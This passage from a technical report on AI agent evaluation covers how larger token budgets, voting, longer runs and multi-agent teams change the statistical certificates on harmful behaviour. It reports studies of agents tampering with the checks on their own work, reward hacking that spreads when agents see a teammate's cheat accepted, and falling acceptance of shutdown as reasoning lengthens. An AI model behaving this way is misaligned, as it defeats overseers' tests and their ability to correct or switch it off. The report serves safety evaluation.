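Two methods with the same KL divergence can also increase risk by very different amounts. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of at most 0.19, and it can at most double the probability of any output, since the output has to be one of the two draws. Another method, such as further training, could have the same KL divergence and raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 2 per cent, more than 20,000 times the original. Best-of-2 is much safer because it limits the density ratio, which is an output's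 new probability divided by its original one. For best-of-N, this ratio is never more than N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences that put increasing weight on the largest ratios. In the limit, these bounds become log N, the logarithm of the same maximum ratio.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a related weakness in training methods that penalise KL divergence. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not negligible, a system can get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than it was before training. The scorers they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better, but they warn that future scorers' errors may be heavy-tailed.

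### Voting

Majority voting doesn't use a scorer, so scorer errors can't affect it, but more votes can still make errors more likely. Li and Long give a margin law for a single question in the paper that supplied the definition of a recipe. The margin is the probability that one sample gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer. Let b be the number of votes and m the number of possible answers.

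- If the margin is positive and equal to Δ, the vote is wrong with probability at most (m − 1) × e^(−bΔ²/2).
- If it is negative and equal to −γ, the vote is right with probability at most e^(−bγ²/2).

The proof compares the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each sample counts as +1 if it gives that wrong answer, −1 if it gives the right one, and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer can win only if the total is zero or more. When the margin is Δ, the expected count per sample is −Δ or lower, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that b samples add up to zero or more. The union bound adds up the chances for all m − 1 wrong answers. Swapping the roles of the two answers proves the second part.

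Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers. On 80 per cent of the questions it is right 60 per cent of the time, and on the other 20 per cent it is right 40 per cent of the time. The binomial distribution gives the results of voting.

| Votes | Right on the 80% group | Wrong on the 20% group | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 9 | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| 25 | 85% | 85% | 71% |
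| 101 | 98% | 98% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises with every row and approaches 80 per cent, while the error rate on the smaller group approaches 100 per cent. The margin law predicts both trends, but its bounds are loose for these numbers of votes. With 101 votes, it guarantees only that the error rate on the larger group is below 14 per cent, but the true rate is about 2 per cent.

Voting also makes the system's accuracy more sensitive to the mix of questions. If the share of questions on which the system's most likely answer is wrong rose from 20 to 40 per cent, accuracy would fall from 56 to 52 per cent with one vote, but from 79 to 60 per cent with 101 votes. A certificate for the larger number of votes would therefore depend more heavily on the test questions being typical of those in use.

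Such questions do not seem rare. When Li and Long took nine samples per problem from two models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on more than a quarter of the problems. An evaluator can look for such questions without running the system at its full budget, because the margin depends only on single samples. The evaluator can estimate each test question's margin by sampling it repeatedly, then use that estimate to calculate the effect of any number of votes.

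### Longer runs

In all the cases so far, the answers come from the tested base distribution. A run of 50 million tokens is different because the agent's early actions determine what it has to deal with later. For example, if the agent makes a mistaken edit at step 80, that edit is part of the program it reads at step 81.

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that treating this as ordinary supervised learning violates the i.i.d. assumption, because the learner's actions influence the situations it meets. A program that learned to drive from recordings of a careful driver may never have seen the edge of the road. If a small error takes it there, it has no example to follow and may make further errors.

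Let T be the number of steps in a task, and ε the learner's chance of a mistake at a step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that if each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². At each step, the chance that the learner makes its first mistake is at most ε on average. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which adds at most T to the total cost. Summing over the T steps gives T × ε × T, or εT².

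Suppose the coding agent takes 100 steps in a million tokens and 5,000 steps in 50 million, and that ε is one in 10,000. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would rise from 0.01 to 0.5, in proportion to the number of steps. The worst-case limit εT² rises from 1 to 2,500.

The worst case can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output, so one mistake can cause many more. With ε at one in 10,000, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 0.5 mistakes over 100 steps and 920 over 5,000, so a sequence 50 times as long has about 1,800 times as many mistakes.

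Measuring ε in the situations the learner itself creates and being able to recover from mistakes can keep the growth closer to linear. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that, with ε measured this way, the extra cost is at most uTε. If an expert could always repair the damage within about three steps, u would be about 3, and the limit for 5,000 steps would be 1.5 instead of 2,500. Their training method, DAgger, works towards this limit by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adding those answers to the training data.

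The firm's tests already have one of these advantages, since the agent created its own situations in all 3,000 runs. The measured risk therefore includes any compounding of errors within the first million tokens. But the uTε limit for 5,000 steps requires an ε that covers all 5,000, and the firm has measured only the first 100. The firm also needs to know whether mistakes are recoverable, as a broken build usually is but deleted customer data may not be.

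### When length does not hurt

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation does not have to get worse with length. They analysed learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. Take an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that chooses among M candidate policies after seeing n complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total payoff falls short of the expert's by at most

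8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where R is the largest total payoff that a run can have. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. With a million candidates, 3,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 4.7 per cent of R, for tasks of 100 steps or of 5,000.

The proof avoids compounding by using the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, rather than at each step. Until they first disagree, they meet the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of whole runs, which keeps the chance of disagreement small. If they disagree, the total reward falls by at most R, however many steps remain.

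The result depends on three conditions. First, R has to stay fixed as tasks get longer. This is reasonable if all that matters is whether the final program works, but if every step can do separate damage, R grows with the length and so does the limit. Second, the learner has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise it has to learn each step separately. Third, the expert's behaviour has to be among the M candidates.

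This last condition is hard to check and may often be false. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it fails, such as when a small model learns to imitate a larger one that it cannot fully represent. They found cases where some available model stays close to the target over the whole sequence, but training by next-token prediction produces one whose error grows with the sequence's length. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove it entirely for a simple class of models.

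Even where all its conditions hold, the theorem requires demonstrations as long as the runs it covers, although longer tasks need not require more of them. To apply it to runs of 50 million tokens, the firm would need complete examples of good work at that length, which it does not have.

### Actions out of reach at the tested budget

Suppose the agent needs at least 8 million tokens to find a way into the system that checks its work. With a cap of 1 million, the probability that it alters the tests is zero, however many trials the firm runs. The probability might be 0.01 per cent or 30 per cent with a cap of 50 million, and the firm can't estimate it from trials run with the lower cap.

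An action that is impossible at the tested budget poses a different problem from one that is only rare. If an action has a probability of one in a million at the tested budget, best-of-50 can raise it to at most 50 in a million. If its probability is zero, the density ratio divides by zero, and no finite ceiling applies once the action becomes possible. Selection and voting among independent runs can't make an impossible action possible by themselves, because they only return outputs that a single run could already produce. A longer run or a new tool can. For example, an agent without access to a customer database cannot delete it, so clean runs without access give no information about what the agent would do with access.

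The effect of a larger budget can vary by task, so it is not always obvious whether the increase has opened up new actions. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran the model Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four levels of reasoning effort. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the number of turns hardly changed as effort rose but the amount of text grew, so the model was reasoning more between roughly the same number of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the average number of turns also increased.

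The difference affects which evidence is still useful. When the agent takes more steps, it can reach situations beyond those in any test run, and errors have longer to compound. When it only thinks for longer between steps, the situations may look familiar, but the agent may choose differently in them, including actions it previously lacked the time to work out. Zeng and colleagues found that the content of the reasoning changed too. On SWE-bench Verified, the share spent checking results grew most, and on the customer-service tasks, the share spent looking things up grew most. The mix of visible actions changed comparatively little. They varied the effort of only this model and measured wasted tokens, not harm, but their comparison suggests a small check: the firm can run a few tasks at two budgets and compare the number of steps and the kinds of action.

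A higher effort setting can change a run from its first token, unlike a higher cap that the agent cannot see. If the setting does so, the firm cannot carry over even the part of its certificate that covers the start of a run.

### A checklist for a larger budget

More than one of these changes can apply to the same system. A firm that raises a budget can go through the following questions.

1. *How many runs will there be over the whole period of use?* With n independent runs and a risk of p per run, use 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the runs share files or messages, p may have changed and needs measuring again.
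2. *Does a scorer or filter choose among the outputs?* Assume the worst case, 1 − (1 − p)^N, unless there is evidence of how the scorer ranks bad outputs. Average accuracy is not enough.
3. *Does the system take a vote?* Sample test questions repeatedly and look for groups in which the most common answer is wrong.
4. *Do runs have more steps?* Compare the new lengths with the longest run in the tests, and find out whether the agent recovers when someone plants a mistake in its earlier work.
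5. *Can the system tell how large its budget is, or has its effort setting changed?* If so, treat the whole run as new, including its beginning.
6. *Can the system do anything that it could not do before?* List new tools and permissions, and any tasks that used to hit the cap unfinished. The old tests give no estimate for actions that were impossible when the evaluators ran them.

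## What evaluators measured when they raised the budget

The firm's 3,000 clean runs have two possible explanations. The coding agent may be unable to do certain kinds of harm within 1 million tokens, such as breaking into the system that checks its work, or it may be able to do them and behave well anyway. The difference matters at larger budgets because extra tokens have made models more capable in most experiments, while behaviour has improved in some and worsened in others.

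### Capability as a curve over compute

AISI and the security company Irregular suspected that the usual limits on hacking exercises led evaluators to underestimate what models could do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

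AISI now describes capability as a curve over compute, because a single score depends on how much compute the evaluator allowed. One summary of the curve is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. On hacking exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If an expert would need a working day to break into the firm's testing system, an evaluator would expect such a model to usually fail after testing it at 2.5 million tokens, but to usually succeed after testing it at 50 million.

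A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take humans longer also require more tokens from an agent. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

On tasks other than hacking, the gains depended on how large the budget already was. AISI reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software tests by about 25 per cent. But evaluators often allow more than 1 million tokens on those tests, and McFadyen and colleagues found little further gain from budgets above the usual range. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer it submitted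 was right.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
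| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. The firm's agent can run tests, so it should benefit from extra compute.

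### Why a capped score is a lower bound

Let C(b) be the probability that an agent completes a task within b tokens. A run that succeeds after 800,000 tokens counts as a success under a cap of 1 million and under any higher cap. A run that hits the cap is unfinished and might have succeeded with more tokens. So if the agent cannot see the cap, C(50 million) is at least as large as C(1 million), but runs capped at 1 million give no upper bound on the difference. Statisticians call the runs that hit the cap censored observations. Similarly, when a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived at least that long.

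The same argument applies to harmful tasks. The firm's limit of one run in a thousand covers only break-ins within 1 million tokens. For 50 million tokens, the clean record gives a lower bound of zero on the risk and no upper bound.

McFadyen and colleagues score a run as 0 until its first correct submission and as 1 from then on, so their curves can never fall. This suits questions about what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. It is less informative about the answer a user ends up with. When they rescored the runs that had no feedback, counting only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

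A curve that has levelled off is better evidence of inability than one that is still rising, but it is not conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak gains to their test procedure and do not rule out larger gains with different tools or a different way of dividing up the tokens. The models they ran are from 2025 and early 2026, and on most of the tests the newer models gained more from large budgets.

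### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single harmful success refutes an argument that an agent is unable to do harm, while an argument that it behaves well needs nearly every run to go well, so the two require different measurements. An agent that passes a task 80 per cent of the time will pass at least one of three independent attempts 99 per cent of the time, but all three only 51 per cent of the time.

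In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on up to 300 tasks. When they made the agents' tools fail at random, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts stayed fairly stable, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the best attempt would have missed most of this loss.

When evaluators raised the reasoning budget from low to high, the share of everyday workflow tasks that Gemini-3.1-Pro passed every time rose by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's share rose by at most 3.7. A firm therefore cannot use tests of another company's model to predict how a larger budget will affect its own. The scores combine finishing the task with obeying safety rules, so they do not show how much of the gain came from safer behaviour.

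Ye and colleagues also found that an ordinary AI judge missed 44 per cent of the safety violations that their own checks of the agents' actions and logs detected. A certificate reflects only the failures that someone notices. If the firm's reviewers miss more in a run of 50 million tokens than in a run of 1 million, a clean record from the longer run will be weaker evidence.

### Longer reasoning

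Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they asked trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as they requested more. In its written reasoning, the model tended to work through every detail in the question, including the irrelevant ones.

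The evaluators also gave models multiple-choice questions about safety, including whether they would accept being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. A certificate that at least 55 per cent of its answers accept shutdown would have been true for its shortest reasoning but false for its longest. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. On most of the other safety questions, no model showed a clear trend.

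These results refute the general rule that longer reasoning never makes a model worse. They do not show how common the problem is, because Gema and colleagues designed the counting questions to expose it and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. A model's statements about being switched off may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent. The longest reasoning budget in the shutdown test was about 16,000 tokens, far fewer than 50 million.

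Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found a large change in the other direction. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, they tested whether models refuse a harmful request whose purpose is clear only from information scattered through a long text. Their safety ratio is the share of responses that do not fully carry out the request. For the open model GPT-oss-120b, it rose from 27.0 per cent at low reasoning effort to 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high. On the longest texts, it rose from 12 to 40 to 63 per cent.

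The likely reason is that the model needs some reasoning to notice the harm. Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, and found that it failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 72.7 per cent of cases at low effort and 13.0 per cent at high effort. In this experiment, an upper limit on risk measured at low effort would still have held at high effort, but an evaluator could not have known that without running the model at high effort. The result also covers only two related models and one kind of request. In addition, the safety ratio counts a model as safe when it tries to help but does so badly, so it does not separate inability from good behaviour.

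In the same experiments, increasing a second resource, the amount of surrounding text, had the opposite effect. Across 15 models, the average safety ratio on these requests fell from 55 per cent with no surrounding text to 42 per cent with 64,000 tokens of it. A long agent run can involve both more reasoning and much more text. Fu and colleagues' results give the firm reason to expect both effects, but the firm can't tell from them which would be larger at 50 million tokens.

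### More turns

Raising an agent's limit cannot reduce the risk of harm if the agent cannot see the limit and harm counts wherever it occurs in a run. If an agent deletes a database in its third turn, that deletion still counts when the run continues to a tenth. C(b), which measures success, rises with b for the same reason.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* ran 180 scenarios at limits of both four and ten turns, and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent at the higher limit, which fits this pattern. If the p-value of 0.035 comes from the usual exact test for paired results, then 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. Those 6 would have stayed unsafe if the longer episodes had continued the shorter ones under a consistent judge, so some of the movement is chance variation between runs or in the judging.

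The extra turns raised the unsafe share much less than they would have if the risk had stayed constant. If every four turns carried a fresh 43.3 per cent risk, about 76 per cent of ten-turn episodes would be unsafe. Most agents that were going to fail apparently did so early, or finished before the extra turns mattered. The unsafe share rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent in scenarios designed to test whether agents become unreliable over many steps, but did not change in scenarios about drifting away from the original objective.

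The experiment's design limits what the firm can conclude. These two risk types make up a far larger share of the 180 scenarios than of the full test suite, and weighting all sixteen types equally would reduce the overall rise from 6.1 points to about 5. Another AI model played the attacker and applied fresh pressure at each turn, so the firm cannot separate the effect of a longer run from that of more pressure. Its bug-fixing agent would not normally face such an attacker. An AI judge decided which episodes were unsafe, and human reviewers agreed with it on 78 per cent of a sample, about as often as they agreed with each other.

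### Whether errors become less consistent

Two agents can have the same risk and fail in very different ways. One might fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, and the other might fail any task one time in ten. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts at the same task. The evaluators measured incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose an agent passes a software test with probability p, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). If p = 0.9, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the total error is 0.1 and the incoherence is 90 per cent.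 If p = 0, the agent fails every time and the incoherence is zero.

The distinction matters when the firm repeats tasks, since extra attempts raise the chance of at least one failure only where errors are inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from several models, on science, coding and safety tasks. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still clearly less consistent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

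This does not mean that raising a budget makes errors less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues instructed models to reason for longer, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The difference may arise because a model writes more when an attempt is already going badly, in which case the extra length does not cause the errors. They did not test raising a cap that the agent cannot see, which differs from an instruction to reason for longer because it lengthens only the runs that the old cap would have cut off.

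High incoherence does not necessarily mean high risk, because it measures only the share of the error that is inconsistent. If the error falls from 10 to 4 per cent while incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, the inconsistent part still falls, from 5 per cent to 3. Inconsistent errors are also easier to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the outputs of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because its actions may be impossible to undo.

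### More agents and cheating that spreads

Agents that work together may change one another's risk of reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

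Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4 per cent did. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so a certificate based on the agent working alone would have greatly understated the cheating among agents that saw an accepted cheat.

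The number of agents made little difference by itself. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But a larger team is more likely to produce a first cheat. If each of 50 agents facing such problems had an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 97 per cent. Once the other agents saw that cheat marked as accepted, their own chance of cheating would no longer be 7 per cent.

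Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated. Vaid tested networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, planting one cheater and leaving all work unlabelled. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12 per cent after three rounds, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

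Cheating did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. If those runs were independent, they would support an upper limit of 3.5 per cent on its rate of cheating in this situation. But most of Vaid's experiments used six runs on each of 14 problems. If this one did too, and the model behaved the same way in all six runs of a problem, there would be only 14 independent observations and the limit would be 19 per cent.

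About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every problem had the same kind of faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are a much better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a real company. The firm can still use them to decide what to vary in its own tests. In those tests, an agent should see the kind of shared record it will see in use, including bad work that a check has accepted.

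### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also become less safe without any agent breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

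Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the cost target allowed treatment for at most 14. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the target and treating more of the patients with sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

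The ranking changed on another task, which was to recommend news articles while keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator therefore could not have used a model's gap on one task to correct a single-agent certificate for another.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 when the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. The analysis is correlational, but an intervention supports it. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system closed the gap for three of the models,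 and combining this with a written safety specification from the manager was more reliable. Group chat and having agents review each other's work did not consistently help.

All the models were from Anthropic, and both tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, which most bug reports do not. The comparison also changed several things at once, since the team had more agents, a manager and work divided into parts. The results therefore don't show what adding a tenth agent would do, or how a team with a different structure would behave. If the firm replaces its single agent with a team, it needs to test the team as it will be organised, including who is responsible for checking the finished program.

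## Testing at larger budgets and extrapolating beyond them

The firm can test its coding agent at 50 million tokens instead of guessing how it behaves there. If the test tasks come from the same stream as the real ones and both have the same token cap, 3,000 clean runs at 50 million tokens support the same upper limit on the rate of harmful runs as 3,000 clean runs at 1 million did, about one in a thousand. But long runs are expensive. The firm may also want to see results from several budgets before choosing one, and choosing that way makes ordinary error margins too optimistic.

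### Choosing a budget after seeing the results

If the firm tries caps of 1, 10 and 50 million tokens, keeps adding test runs until the results look clear, and picks the cap that did best, part of that cap's good record is probably luck. Li and Long measured this effect using two models' recorded answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They repeatedly drew 150 problems at random, picked the recipe with the fewest errors, and computed an ordinary upper limit on its error rate, which should be too low only 5 per cent of the time. The limit was below the error rate on the remaining problems in more than 8 per cent of draws when they chose among four or five voting budgets, and in about 22 per cent when they chose among 25 or more recipes.

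Their own certificate stays valid however often the analyst looks at the results, whenever the analyst stops testing, and whichever declared recipe the analyst picks. It extends the PAC-Bayes bound. If the analyst declares M recipes with equal prior weight and the chosen one has no failures in n tests, then with 95 per cent confidence

risk ≤ 1 − e^(−s), where s = [ln M + ln(2√n × n(n + 1) / 0.05)] / n

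The factor n(n + 1) lets the analyst stop at any time. Li and Long allow the limit for a test of size n to be wrong with probability 5 per cent divided by n(n + 1). Over all possible sizes, these probabilities add up to exactly 5 per cent. All the limits therefore hold together with 95 per cent confidence, whichever one the analyst ends up using.

With three recipes and no failures, the certified limit is 52.1 per cent after 16 tests, 7.0 per cent after 256 and 2.1 per cent after 1,024. After 3,000 clean runs at each of its three caps, the firm could certify a limit of 0.82 per cent. If it had fixed the number of runs in advance and divided the 5 per cent among the three caps, it could have certified 0.14 per cent. Being free to stop at any time therefore makes the limit much looser, and a firm that can commit to a number of runs should do so. Li and Long also report that another method that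 allows stopping at any time gave tighter limits on their data.

Choosing among budgets raises the limit much less, because M enters only as ln M / n. Declaring 300 caps instead of three would raise the firm's limit from 0.82 to 0.98 per cent. Li and Long proved that, in the worst case, any certificate that remains valid after such a choice must be looser by about this much. In one simulation, they created 128 recipes that all fail exactly half the time and tested each on 256 examples. The recipe with the fewest observed failures failed on only 41.9 per cent of its examples on average, and an ordinary limit computed for it held in only 39 per cent of trials.

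On real data, the certified limit held but was well above the observed error rate. Li and Long used 659 GSM8K problems to choose among four voting budgets for the model gpt-4.1-mini. The chosen budget of five votes had an error rate of 3.9 per cent both on those problems and on 660 others, while the certified limit was 10.9 per cent. They calculate that at this error rate it would take about 1,850 problems to bring the limit down to twice the observed rate.

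The certificate covers only declared recipes, so a firm that declares caps up to 50 million tokens and later wants 100 million needs a new audit on fresh tasks. Declaring a very long list would have little downside, but the certificate would still give no useful limit for a cap that the firm never runs.

One set of runs can cover many budgets. Li and Long collected nine answers per problem and used the first five to evaluate five-vote recipes. The firm can do the same with token caps if the agent cannot see them. A run that used 50 million tokens also shows what would have happened with a cap of 10 million, so the firm only has to pay for runs at the highest cap.

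To find out whether one cap is riskier than another, the firm should test both on the same tasks rather than certify each separately, because much of the variation between tasks then cancels out. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Long needed 935 GSM8K problems to establish that nine votes beat one. Showing this with two separate certificates would have taken about 21,000.

### The cost of re-testing

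By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that risk is below p takes about 3/p runs with no failures. AISI reports that its hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At those prices, the firm would pay the following to test the agent at 50 million tokens.

| Limit on risk | Clean runs needed | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $60 a run |
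|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30 million | $180 million |

Many firms can afford to test for a limit of 0.1 per cent, but not for one in a million. Testing also takes time. A firm that receives 1,000 bug reports a week would need 58 years to collect 3 million of them, and repeating old reports would not speed this up. Someone also has to check the runs for harm. At an hour per run, 3,000 runs would occupy one reviewer for about a year and a half, and 3 million would occupy 1,500 reviewers for a year.

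The agent also has to be much safer than the limit the firm hopes to prove. If its true risk is 0.05 per cent, half the limit of 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is only 22 per cent. The firm would then probably see at least one harmful run and need a larger test.

If the agent cannot tell how many tokens it has left, the firm can reuse most of its old tests. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 runs hit the cap of 1 million tokens. The other 2,700 finished before it, so they would have been the same under a cap of 50 million. If the firm saved the state of the 300 unfinished runs, it can resume them with the higher cap. If they all stay clean, it has 3,000 clean runs under the 50 million cap, for at most $18,000 at AISI's prices.

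### Raising the budget in stages

The firm could raise the cap in stages, to 2, 5, 10, 20 and then 50 million tokens, testing the agent at each cap and then using it there before moving on. A problem that begins at 4 million tokens would probably be found at the second stage, before the agent had used more than 5 million tokens on any customer's program.

If the firm allows a 5 per cent chance of a false limit at each of five stages, the chance that at least one limit is false could be as high as 25 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, it can allow 1 per cent per stage, but each stage then needs about 4,600 clean runs instead of about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1 per cent.

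If the firm does not know how many stages there will be, it can allow an error of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1) at stage k, the same weights that Li and Long use for test sizes. The first stage gets 2.5 per cent and needs about 3,700 clean runs, and the fifth gets 0.17 per cent and needs about 6,400. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many stages follow. The number of runs grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error.

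The firm can avoid splitting the 5 per cent if it fixes the order of the stages and the limit in advance, and stops for good at the first stage that fails. It could then accept a cap that is too risky only by passing the lowest cap at which the risk exceeds the limit, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent. But a firm whose agent fails at 10 million tokens will usually want to repair it and try again. Each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the firm must then split the 5 per cent. The repaired agent is also a new system, so the original agent's certificates at lower caps don't apply to it.

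An agent that needs 30 million tokens to break into the testing system would pass every stage up to 20 million. The stages limit the damage the firm risks before it finds a problem, but the firm still needs to test at 50 million tokens.

### Forecasting the worst case over more queries

Testing directly for very rare failures takes many runs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict failures that no test run has shown. A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply once in a thousand attempts, so each query has its own probability of producing the harmful output. These probabilities differ between queries even when every output in the test was harmless. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the highest of them to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

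The forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful output for each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

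Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives p as 0.01 per cent for the top one in a hundred and 0.1 per cent for the top one in a thousand. Between the two, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters of its value. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by three-quarters again. For the top one in 10,000, −ln p would be 5.2 and p would be 0.6 per cent. For the top one in 100,000, p would be 2 per cent, twenty times the highest value that the line gives for the test itself.

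The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a straight line on this plot. The researchers assumed that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern and checked this by experiment.

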